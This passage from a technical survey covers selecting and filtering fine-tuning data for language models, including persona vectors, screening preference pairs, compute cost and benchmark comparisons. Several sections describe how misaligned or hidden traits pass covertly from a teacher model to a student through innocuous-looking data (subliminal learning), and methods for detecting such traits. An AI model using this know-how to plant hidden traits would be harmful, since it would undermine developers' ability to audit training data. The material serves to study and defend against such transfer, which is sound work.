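WildGuard, the safety classifier from the DATE-LM tests, correctly marked all the advice as unsafe, but its confidence was a poor guide to which examples mattered. When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate no more than filtering with EK-FAC.

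Influence scores are only a partial remedy. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of misalignment by five percentage points, and training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. The scores worked best for the model used to compute them and transferred only partly to other models.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the procedure for finding a persona vector needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It collects activations for answers that show the trait and answers that do not, averages each group and subtracts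 one average from the other.

To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the model first writes its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt. The score, called the projection difference, is

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer. Suppose sycophantic answers have an average activation of (3, 1) and other answers (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. If a training answer has the activation (2.5, 0.4) and the model's own answer has (0.5, 0.6), the score is 2.0, so training should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer has (2.4, 0.6), the score is only 0.1, because the model already answers that way.

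*Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* reports that training data with higher scores strengthened the trait more. Anthropic also tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*, the method found examples that promoted sycophancy, hallucination or a trait labelled "evil", including some that a judge model had missed and that did not look obviously bad to people. The judge may have missed them because it was given only the example, while the projection difference also depends on what this particular model would have written.

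*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the projection difference roughly approximates an influence function whose target is the activation along $v$ instead of the loss on a query. The approximation leaves out the Hessian and ignores how a change in parameters carries over from one text to another. The second omission probably matters more when the training data and the test questions are very different.

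Their retraining tests fit that expectation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, each made up of half sound and half flawed examples, and removed the examples that each method ranked worst. Concept Influence, which keeps the terms that the approximation drops, did best on all four. Projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on extreme opinions and bad medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but was less reliable on maths solutions with mistakes. A simpler score, the vector filter, skips the model's own answer and uses only $v^\top a(x,y)$. It sometimes failed completely on the maths data.

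The vector filter did best on OASST1, a set of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest also raised instruction following to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. Filtering therefore did not reduce measured capability. However, the "evil" score also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from using a smaller set.

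### Screening preference pairs

The same idea works for preference data, where each pair contains two answers to compare. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests after DPO that it had refused after SFT. Goodfire computed the SFT model's activations on the SFT and DPO models' answers to such requests, and averaged the differences to get a direction. It computed the same kind of activation difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggests that many of these pairs were mislabelled.

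| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Reported effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No loss in maths, instruction following or willingness to answer harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 78% | Small drop in maths |
| Remove the data of the 4 worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No drop in maths |

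When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, ranking them by activations reduced harmful answers more than ranking them with a judge or a version of LESS. The other two methods did better than activations when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs.

Goodfire's method starts from a model that already misbehaves. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict what DPO will teach. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as a refusal or bold text. They compare how often groups of these features appear in preferred and rejected answers. For example, if refusals appeared in 10% of the preferred answers to unsafe requests and 40% of the rejected ones, DPO would probably teach the model to refuse less often.

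They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and the preference pairs in Dolci, a public training collection. Predictions for features across the dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall after DPO.

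Deletion is not always the best response to an unwanted trait in the data. When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in training data, changing the training signal, for instance by subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, worked better for diffuse traits than deleting the tokens that expressed them.

### False positives and weak effects

A screen also removes harmless examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee counted these by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and having each screening method remove the 6,000 examples it ranked worst.

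| Method | Risky examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |

The activation classifier discarded 24% of the harmless conversations, while the judge discarded less than 3%. The judge had an advantage because the bad advice was visible in the text. As in the DATE-LM tests, finding more bad examples did not guarantee a better result. EK-FAC removed more of them than the method based on changes in activations, but left twice as much misalignment.

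Filtering did much less on an ordinary dataset. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from Dolci and chose seven resulting behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest was no better than removing a random 10%, whichever method was used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but the model kept using such phrases after filtering. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours to some degree.

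Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned these behaviours in a late stage of pretraining that included assistant-style text, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before that stage. The experiments used a small sample of the full dataset, and one reader who tried to repeat the measurements got 69% for a starting figure that Rosser and Lee give as 29%. If the reader is right, fine-tuning caused less of that behaviour than they thought, and a filter had less to remove.

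Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples most associated with it made the model refuse harmful requests less often. Adding them to a training set of only coding problems made a model begin to refuse. In the DATE-LM tests, influence methods often failed to distinguish refusals from unsafe answers. A safety filter with that fault could delete the examples that teach a model to refuse, so developers should test refusals as well as general ability after filtering.

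Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model read a dataset and predict which bad behaviours training on it would cause, then used the predictions to help a classifier remove examples. They tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, all of which had passed content moderation. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models, with one tie. Results were mixed when filtering was compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the measure of bad behaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, a difference within the margin of error.

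### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also pass on a trait when none of its examples mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
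3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The strength of the effect depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. When the animal was the wolf and both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt, Qwen2.5 7B named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure reached 97.9% with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nature Asia reports that number lists from a misaligned teacher also led students to give harmful answers, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

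Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), and later attempts to transfer traits between different base models have had mixed results. Most of the traits tested were simple preferences. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they trained with the default system prompt but left it out during testing. The effect was also generally weak when the LoRA adapters were very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They conclude that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA settings, though OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes the GPT models.

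Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same base model towards the teacher in parameter space. This doesn't contradict Nief and colleagues, because the proof is about the direction of the movement, and the resulting change in behaviour may be too small to detect.

Ordinary text can carry a trait as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a biased teacher model's paraphrases, which had passed strict checks for faithfulness. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the teacher's preference for them. However, part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's number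 lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and these kept 40% to 92% of the effect in a small model.

Content filtering cannot show that synthetic data are safe when the teacher and student share a base model. Testing the teacher for unwanted traits makes more sense, as does recording which model wrote each example, so that a developer can remove everything from a bad source. A teacher with a different base model is probably safer, but using one conflicts with the advice in GRAPE to pick the answers to which the student's base model assigns the highest probability, since those are likely to come from closely related models.

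Testing the teacher works only if the developer knows what to test for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find an unknown trait. They fine-tune copies of the base model on several different datasets from one teacher and record how each run changes the parameters. The trait should change them by a similar amount every time, while changes due to skills should vary with the task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$.

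Suppose three datasets move the parameters by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 4 and 6 along a skill's direction. If the two vary independently, dividing each mean by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, although the skill's average change is four times as large. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, the method recovered the animal preferences, and removing the direction it found from the parameter changes suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance. But the formula always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. A developer therefore has to amplify the direction in a model and check whether the model's behaviour changes before removing anything.

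## Counting the cost of selection

A selected subset can be better training data than a random one and still not be worth the compute needed to find it. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two plans that each spend 100 units of compute on training. The selected data produce the better model, but finding them took another 20 units. If the whole budget is 100 units, selecting the data leaves 80 for training, while choosing at random leaves nearly 100. The selected data still produce the better model if the last 20 units of training add almost nothing, but may not if the model is still improving at that point.

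Comparisons at equal training size leave out the cost of selection. A developer with a fixed total budget also needs to know whether spending part of it on selection produces a better model than spending all of it on training.

### Estimating the compute

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and about $6N$ for a training step, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Rethinking Data Selection* uses this approximation. Yin and Rush counted the operations in more detail for the Llama 2 models and got 12% to 20% more than $6N$.

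Take a 7-billion-parameter model and a pool of one million examples of 500 tokens each. One epoch on the full pool costs

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^8) = 2.1 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

The table gives the cost of this and other steps, assuming a GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. For each scoring method, the last column shows how much random data one could train on for the combined cost of scoring and training on the best 5%.

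| Step | Operations | GPU cost | Random data for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the 7B model on the full pool | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | $117 | – |
| Train the 7B model on 5% | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ | $6 | 5% of the pool |
| Score with the 7B model, one pass | 7 × 10¹⁸ | $39 | 38% of the pool |
| 7B gradients at four checkpoints | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | $467 | Four epochs on the full pool |
| Score with a 0.5B model, one pass | 5 × 10¹⁷ | $3 | 7% of the pool |
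| 0.5B gradients at four checkpoints | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $33 | 34% of the pool |

A 5% subset chosen by the 7B model's perplexity therefore has to beat a random 38% subset, while one chosen by the 0.5B model has to beat only a random 7%. IFD needs two passes, so it takes up to twice as much compute as perplexity. LESS first trains for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, which adds the compute of a fifth of an epoch on the full data. LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen parameters, so training and gradient scoring use closer to $4N$ per token. A scoring pass with the same model then takes as much compute as half an epoch of training, instead of a third.

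In this example, training on all the data costs only $117, so saving compute is a weak reason to select data. Selection may still be worthwhile if it produces a better model. Three epochs with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,500, and the saving would start to matter.

Actual compute can be much higher than these estimates. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) timed several methods on 200,000 examples with Qwen3 8B. Superfiltering took 0.8 GPU-hours, DEITA took 5.7 and LESS took about 280. At their training speed, LESS used as much GPU time as 12 epochs of training on the full pool, about three times what the rule of thumb predicts. Computing gradients one example at a time probably uses a GPU less efficiently than training in batches.

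They also compared the trained models, using a pool of 50,000 examples and a utility score that measures improvement on held-out tasks. LESS took 70 GPU-hours to choose 1,000 examples and scored 0.548. A random 1,000 scored 0.549, and the full pool scored 0.548. Their own method, which first decides how many examples to take from each of eight domains, scored 0.694 after 16 GPU-hours of preparation. A simpler rule for dividing the budget among the domains scored 0.666 with almost no recorded GPU time, but the comparison did not count the time needed to produce the example rankings that the rule borrowed.

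### Judge calls and human labels

Suppose a judge model rates the same million examples, and each call has 700 input tokens (the example plus 200 tokens of instructions) and 10 output tokens. The prices below are the discounted batch rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* from November 2026 and OpenAI's *Pricing* from September 2026, except for the embedding model, which has no batch discount. The embedding model needs only the example as input.

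| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | $0.02 / – | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.60 | $76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $750 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $3,750 |

Rating the pool with the smallest judge costs about as much as one pass with the 7B model. Rating it with one of the strongest judges costs more than 25 times as much as training on the whole pool. If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each score, the cost triples with both Haiku and Fable. A trained quality scorer avoids most of this expense. Fable could rate 10,000 examples for $30, and a 0.5B model trained on those ratings could score the rest for about $3.

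Human labels cost far more, and their price depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts simple category labels for hate speech on TikTok at 8.3 cents each from people and 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2. For preference pairs, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports costs of $0.10 to $0.70, with annotators taking between ten seconds and five minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. Buying from a specialist company also requires a large minimum commitment. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of about $500,000 as small.

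Banerjee and colleagues compared human pairs with synthetic pairs, which one model writes and another labels for a total of 1 to 2 cents each. For helpfulness training, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. They trained three models with SFT and then DPO, using budgets of $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data and $13,000 for human data alone. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarisation.

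Training on a small human dataset could even lower performance. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate on summaries fell from 0.41 to 0.20 after training on 230 human pairs, and recovered only with about 6,000 pairs. For $13,000, mixing the two kinds of data gave no better average results than using the better kind alone.

These results depend heavily on the assumed price. At Skywork's lowest figure of $0.10 per pair, the 10,000 pairs in the $13,000 tier would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. The win rates also came from a judge model, though in a small check it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

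The amount active learning can save depends on the price of a label. Halving a set of 10,000 pairs saves $6,500 at $1.30 per pair, but only about $50 at about $0.01 per pair, the price of synthetic helpfulness pairs.

### Yin and Rush's experiments

Yin and Rush tested selection under a total budget by fine-tuning more than 600 models. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B. They trained for one epoch on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of 95.7 million tokens from four instruction datasets. The target tasks were MMLU, BBH and IFEval.

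They compared random selection with BM25, embeddings from a 220-million-parameter encoder, perplexity and LESS. For perplexity, they fine-tuned the scoring model on the query set, then selected the middle-ranked examples for MMLU and the top-ranked examples for BBH. A 7B model computed the scores for both perplexity and LESS, whatever the size of the model they later trained. The table converts their compute estimates into shares of one training epoch on the full pool.

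| Method | Operations for selection | Share of an epoch, 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 98% | 17% |

For the 7B model, BM25 and embeddings clearly gave the best scores relative to total compute. Results for Llama 3 8B were nearly identical. At 13B, these two methods were still the better choice, although perplexity became competitive when the training set was larger than 5% of the pool. Perplexity and LESS outperformed them only at 70B, and only when the training set exceeded 5% of the pool.

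Yin and Rush's estimate of 1.8 epochs favors LESS, because they derived it from the running times in the original LESS paper. The rule of thumb would give 4.2 epochs for the four checkpoints and the preliminary run. The higher figure would have made LESS look even worse for the smaller models.

When they counted only training compute, the ranking reversed. LESS did best, followed closest by perplexity. The selection methods that used more compute found better data, but for a small model this helped less than using the same compute for extra training.

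To estimate where the expensive methods start to pay, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to the results for each method:

$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar{P} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|\mathcal{D}|)}\right).$$

Here $P_0$ is the score before fine-tuning, $\bar{P}$ is the highest score training can reach, $C(k)$ is the compute used to select $k$ examples and train on them, and $C(|\mathcal{D}|)$ is the compute used to train on the full pool. A larger $\lambda$ means the method gains more from each unit of compute. Extending the curves from the 7B and 13B results suggested that selecting data by perplexity is worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and that using LESS is worthwhile when it is about 10 times the size.

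These ratios are rough. Taken literally, the formula predicts that selection alone raises the score, because $C(k)$ is above zero when $k$ is zero. The 70B results support the ratio of 10, but Yin and Rush trained no model between 13B and 70B to test the ratio of 5. They also trained for only one epoch and left out trained quality scorers.

Using the same gradients for several tasks reduces the compute needed for each task. Yin and Rush calculated how many tasks would have to share gradients for LESS to match the best score any method achieved with the same total compute, and how many for it to exceed that score.

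| Target task | Trained model | Tasks to match | Tasks to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 10 | 20 |
| MMLU | 13B | 5 | 10 |
| BBH | 7B | 10 | – |
| BBH | 13B | 5 | 10 |
| IFEval | 7B | 5 | 10 |
| IFEval | 13B | 2 | 5 |

Dividing the compute LESS uses by the number of tasks in the "match" column gives 18% to 49% of an epoch per trained model. The figure for a single 70B model is 17%. A developer considering gradient scores could therefore start by checking whether computing them takes less than about a fifth of an epoch per trained model.

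### The break-even condition

Luo and colleagues give a simple test of whether selection saves compute. Let $\alpha$ be the number of tokens used in training, counting repeats, as a share of those in a full training run. Let $\rho$ be the cost of selection divided by the cost of that run, and $\mu$ the cost of keeping scores up to date, on the same scale. Selection and training together cost less than the full run if

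$$\rho < 1 - \alpha - \mu.$$

In the worked case, training on 5% of the data for one epoch gives $\alpha = 0.05$, so selection has to use less compute than 0.95 of an epoch on the full dataset if the scores need no updating. One pass with the 7B model ($\rho = 0.33$) meets this condition, as does computing gradients with the 0.5B model ($\rho = 0.29$). Computing gradients with the 7B model ($\rho = 4$) meets it only if at least five training runs share the gradients.

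A random subset also meets this condition, and drawing one takes almost no compute. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, point out that reuse can therefore bring a selector's compute below that of full training, but never below that of random selection. Any benefit over random selection has to come from a better model.

Liu and Han tested this on image classifiers, counting selection time and letting each method use its best combination of subset size and training length. Random selection or training on the full dataset did best at all 16 budget levels on two datasets. In one case, a selector called Herding gained 3.9 points over a random 10% of the images. Random selection would have needed about 14% of the images to match it, while Herding's selection took as long as training on 30% would have.

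Choosing a smaller subset saves little time, because at least 95% of Herding's selection time went to scanning the whole pool. When Herding scanned only half the pool, it kept 92% of its advantage over random selection with a 5% subset and 73% with a 10% subset. The overall result may be too pessimistic for language models. These classifiers were trained from scratch and kept improving with more data, while the gains from more fine-tuning data often level off early, so giving up some of that data does less harm.

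Selection can save more compute than it uses in longer training runs. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.1-billion-parameter model did better with one billion selected tokens than with ten billion tokens without selection. This reduced GPU-hours 3.9-fold, including those used for selection. Luo and colleagues cite a similar case in which removing near-duplicates from pretraining data saved about 4,300 GPU-hours of training and used 888 to compute embeddings.

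### What can be reused and what forces a rescore

Some methods do most of their computation once, before any target is known, while others repeat it for every target or do it during training. The table adapts Luo and colleagues' account of what remains after each method has run.

| What the developer keeps | Where the main cost falls | What it can serve | What forces a rescore |
|---|---|---|---|
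| Embeddings | One pass over the pool | Other targets and models | New examples in the pool |
| Quality scores | One round of judge calls or scoring | Other models | A new definition of quality |
| Gradient features | A preliminary run, then gradients for the pool | Other targets, and sometimes larger models | A new base model or a later stage of training |
| Selected subset | Already paid | Repeat runs and sometimes other models | A change of target, pool, model or training stage that alters the ranking |
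| Scores computed during training, as in LEAD | Every training step | Mainly the current run | Continuous updating |

A developer who has to rescore data need not rescore all of it. New examples need embeddings, but existing embeddings remain valid, and Su and colleagues' partial refresh recomputes only the most promising gradients. If another organisation has published the scores, the developer only has to download and check them. A larger budget can change which examples are worth choosing, so the developer may need a new cut-off or a different mix of data even if the ranking is still valid.

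Reusing stored gradient features for several models can greatly reduce the compute per model. Zhao and colleagues report about 352 GPU-hours for the preliminary run and gradients, less than one hour to choose a training set from the stored features, and 32 hours to train on it. One model therefore takes about 385 GPU-hours. If models for different targets share the preliminary run and gradients, the average falls to about 68 GPU-hours for ten models and about 51 for twenty.

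Methods that need less compute reach this point sooner. *OnceSelect* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, trains a selector that takes 0.68 GPU-hours for its first selection from 625,000 examples and about 0.18 for a repeat. Three models from two families, trained on the same selected 15% subset, reached between 99.9% and 106.7% of their full-data performance. By contrast, *TRIM* (2025) reports that a method that records losses over a full training run took 27.96 hours to prepare, compared with 1.41 hours for the short preliminary run that the other methods shared.

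Zhang and colleagues' domain-mixing method takes 16 GPU-hours to prepare. Each later run on 1,000 examples saves about 0.47 GPU-hours compared with the simpler domain rule on 5,000. It takes about 35 runs to save as much compute as the preparation used, although the resulting models are also slightly better (0.694 against 0.678).

### Choosing a procedure

The table below lists suggestions for what to try first. "One epoch" means the compute needed to train the final model once on the full pool. The thresholds come mainly from Yin and Rush's single-epoch experiments, so a developer should test each choice against randomly selected data using the same total compute, including the compute used for selection.

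| Total budget | Target tasks | Reuse | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one epoch | None, for a general assistant | None | Random data, published quality scores or a scorer below 1B parameters |
| Less than one epoch | One | None | BM25 or embeddings from a small encoder |
| One epoch or more | One or a few | None | The full pool, compared with BM25 or embeddings. Add perplexity if the final model is at least 5 times the scorer's size, and gradients if it is at least 10 times |
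| Enough to compute gradients once | 10 to 20 or more | Same pool and base model | Stored gradient features |
| Any | One or a few | Same subset for many runs | The method with the best subset at equal size, with its cost divided by the number of runs |
| Any | Several | Pool or base model changes often | Embeddings from a separate encoder, adding only the new examples |
| Mostly spent on human labels | Any | Labels kept for later models | Synthetic pairs first, then active learning for comparisons that need people |

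## Checking that a gain holds on larger pools, other models and other skills

Most of the experiments described so far selected about 10,000 examples from pools of 50,000 to 300,000. Developers of widely used models often select hundreds of thousands from several million, and a method's lead over random selection may not hold at that scale. The lead can also depend on the base model, the training settings, the choice of tests and the judge.

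### From 200,000 examples to 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues tested nine selection methods at this larger scale, including RDS+, which compares a model's hidden states. They combined the datasets used for Tulu 2 without the downsampling its developers had applied. The pool had 5.8 million examples, 94% of them from FLAN and Open Orca.

Two of the nine methods drew examples at random, one keeping the pool's proportions (unbalanced) and the other taking equal numbers from each source as far as possible (balanced). For each method, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two epochs and averaged its scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDiQA, HumanEval, AlpacaEval and SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages.

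| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
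| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

LESS has no results for the full pool because computing gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints exceeded the compute budget. RDS+ gained 4.1 points from the larger pool, mostly because its GSM8K score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 and its AlpacaEval score from 42.3 to 53.5. NV-Embed appears to get worse because of its AlpacaEval score, but its average on the other six tests rose from 45.8 to 46.7.

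In the first two columns, the methods that use a query set had an advantage because they selected a separate training set for each test. In the last column, each method produced one model for all seven tests, and RDS+'s lead over balanced random selection was 3.4 points, compared with 9.4 in the middle column. More than half of the 3.4 came from GSM8K. RDS+ still beat the official human-curated Tulu 2 mixture of the same size, which scored 49.5. The random rows are averages of three runs, and all other rows are single runs.

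Ivison and colleagues then selected 939,000 examples from the 4.8 million behind Tulu 3, a newer collection, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. RDS+ scored 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7 and the official mixture 73.3. Without AlpacaEval, RDS+ leads random selection by less than half a point.

The second pool also reversed one conclusion. On the Tulu 2 pool, RDS+ scored 50.9 with queries from the seven target tasks and 50.4 with queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. This suggested that a general query set could work when the target tasks are unknown. On the Tulu 3 pool, however, RDS+ with Arena Hard queries scored 67.3, seven points below random selection. Its TyDiQA score was 49.4, compared with 68.8 for balanced random data.

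### When RDS+ repays its compute

Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, matched training on all 5.8 million (50.9 against 50.8). Selecting more than a million examples with RDS+ gave better results than using the full pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the benefits of RDS+ justify its compute once it selects about 326,000 examples.

By the paper's formula, scoring the pool takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million examples, so the equal-compute comparison for RDS+ is a random set of about 2.3 million examples. The formula seems to count two scoring passes, but RDS+ needs only one. With one pass, the random set would have 1.3 million examples, which strengthens the case for RDS+.

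Small selections look much worse on this measure. Scoring the Tulu 3 pool took 87 GPU-hours, while training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour. A developer who needs only 10,000 examples could save most of that compute by scoring a random part of the pool, but would lose some of the close matches that made the larger pool useful.

### Five random draws from large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* that methods with good results on small pools performed poorly on large ones. Their large pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of people talking to ChatGPT. From each pool they selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods and drew five random sets of the same size.

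Three of the six methods are new here. SelectIT has the model rate each example and gives more weight to ratings that stay stable when the prompt changes. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples whose embeddings are farthest from those already chosen. ZIP selects sets of examples that a compression program cannot shrink much, because repetitive text compresses well. The table gives averages over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and two versions of the IFEval score.

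| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Random, worst to best draw | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
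| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest examples | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results for the six methods, five beat the best random draw, nine fell within the random range and ten were below the worst draw. Choosing the longest examples from each cluster of similar ones beat every random draw for Llama 3 but not for Qwen2. Fine-tuning on any of these sets, including the full pools, lowered both models' MMLU scores, a drop that the averages don't show.

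The study put some methods at a disadvantage. LESS needs examples of a target task, but the study gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool, so it had no real target. The study also used a simplified version of DiverseEvol because of memory limits. The paper's significance tests found no method better than random selection, but the tests pooled scores from very different benchmarks and so had little power. The comparison with five separate draws is stronger evidence.

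### Why scores fail on large mixed pools

In a pool from one source, most examples have a similar format, so differences in score can reflect differences in quality. In a mixed pool, the score may mostly separate one source from another. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD favoured ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, while high perplexity favoured FLAN, which has many very short answers. This fits IFD's results with 326,000 examples. Its AlpacaEval score of 57.4 was the second best in the main comparison, behind 59.4 for RDS+ with Arena Hard queries. But it scored 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for balanced random data.

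On OpenHermes, the instructions selected by IFD averaged only 42 tokens, and selecting by loss produced simple instructions with long responses. When Xia and colleagues took the highest-loss examples from each of many clusters instead of from the whole pool, the average score rose from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2 and from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama 3. Both results are within the range of the random draws, so clustering made loss-based selection about as good as random selection, but no better. With IFD, clustering slightly lowered Qwen2's score.

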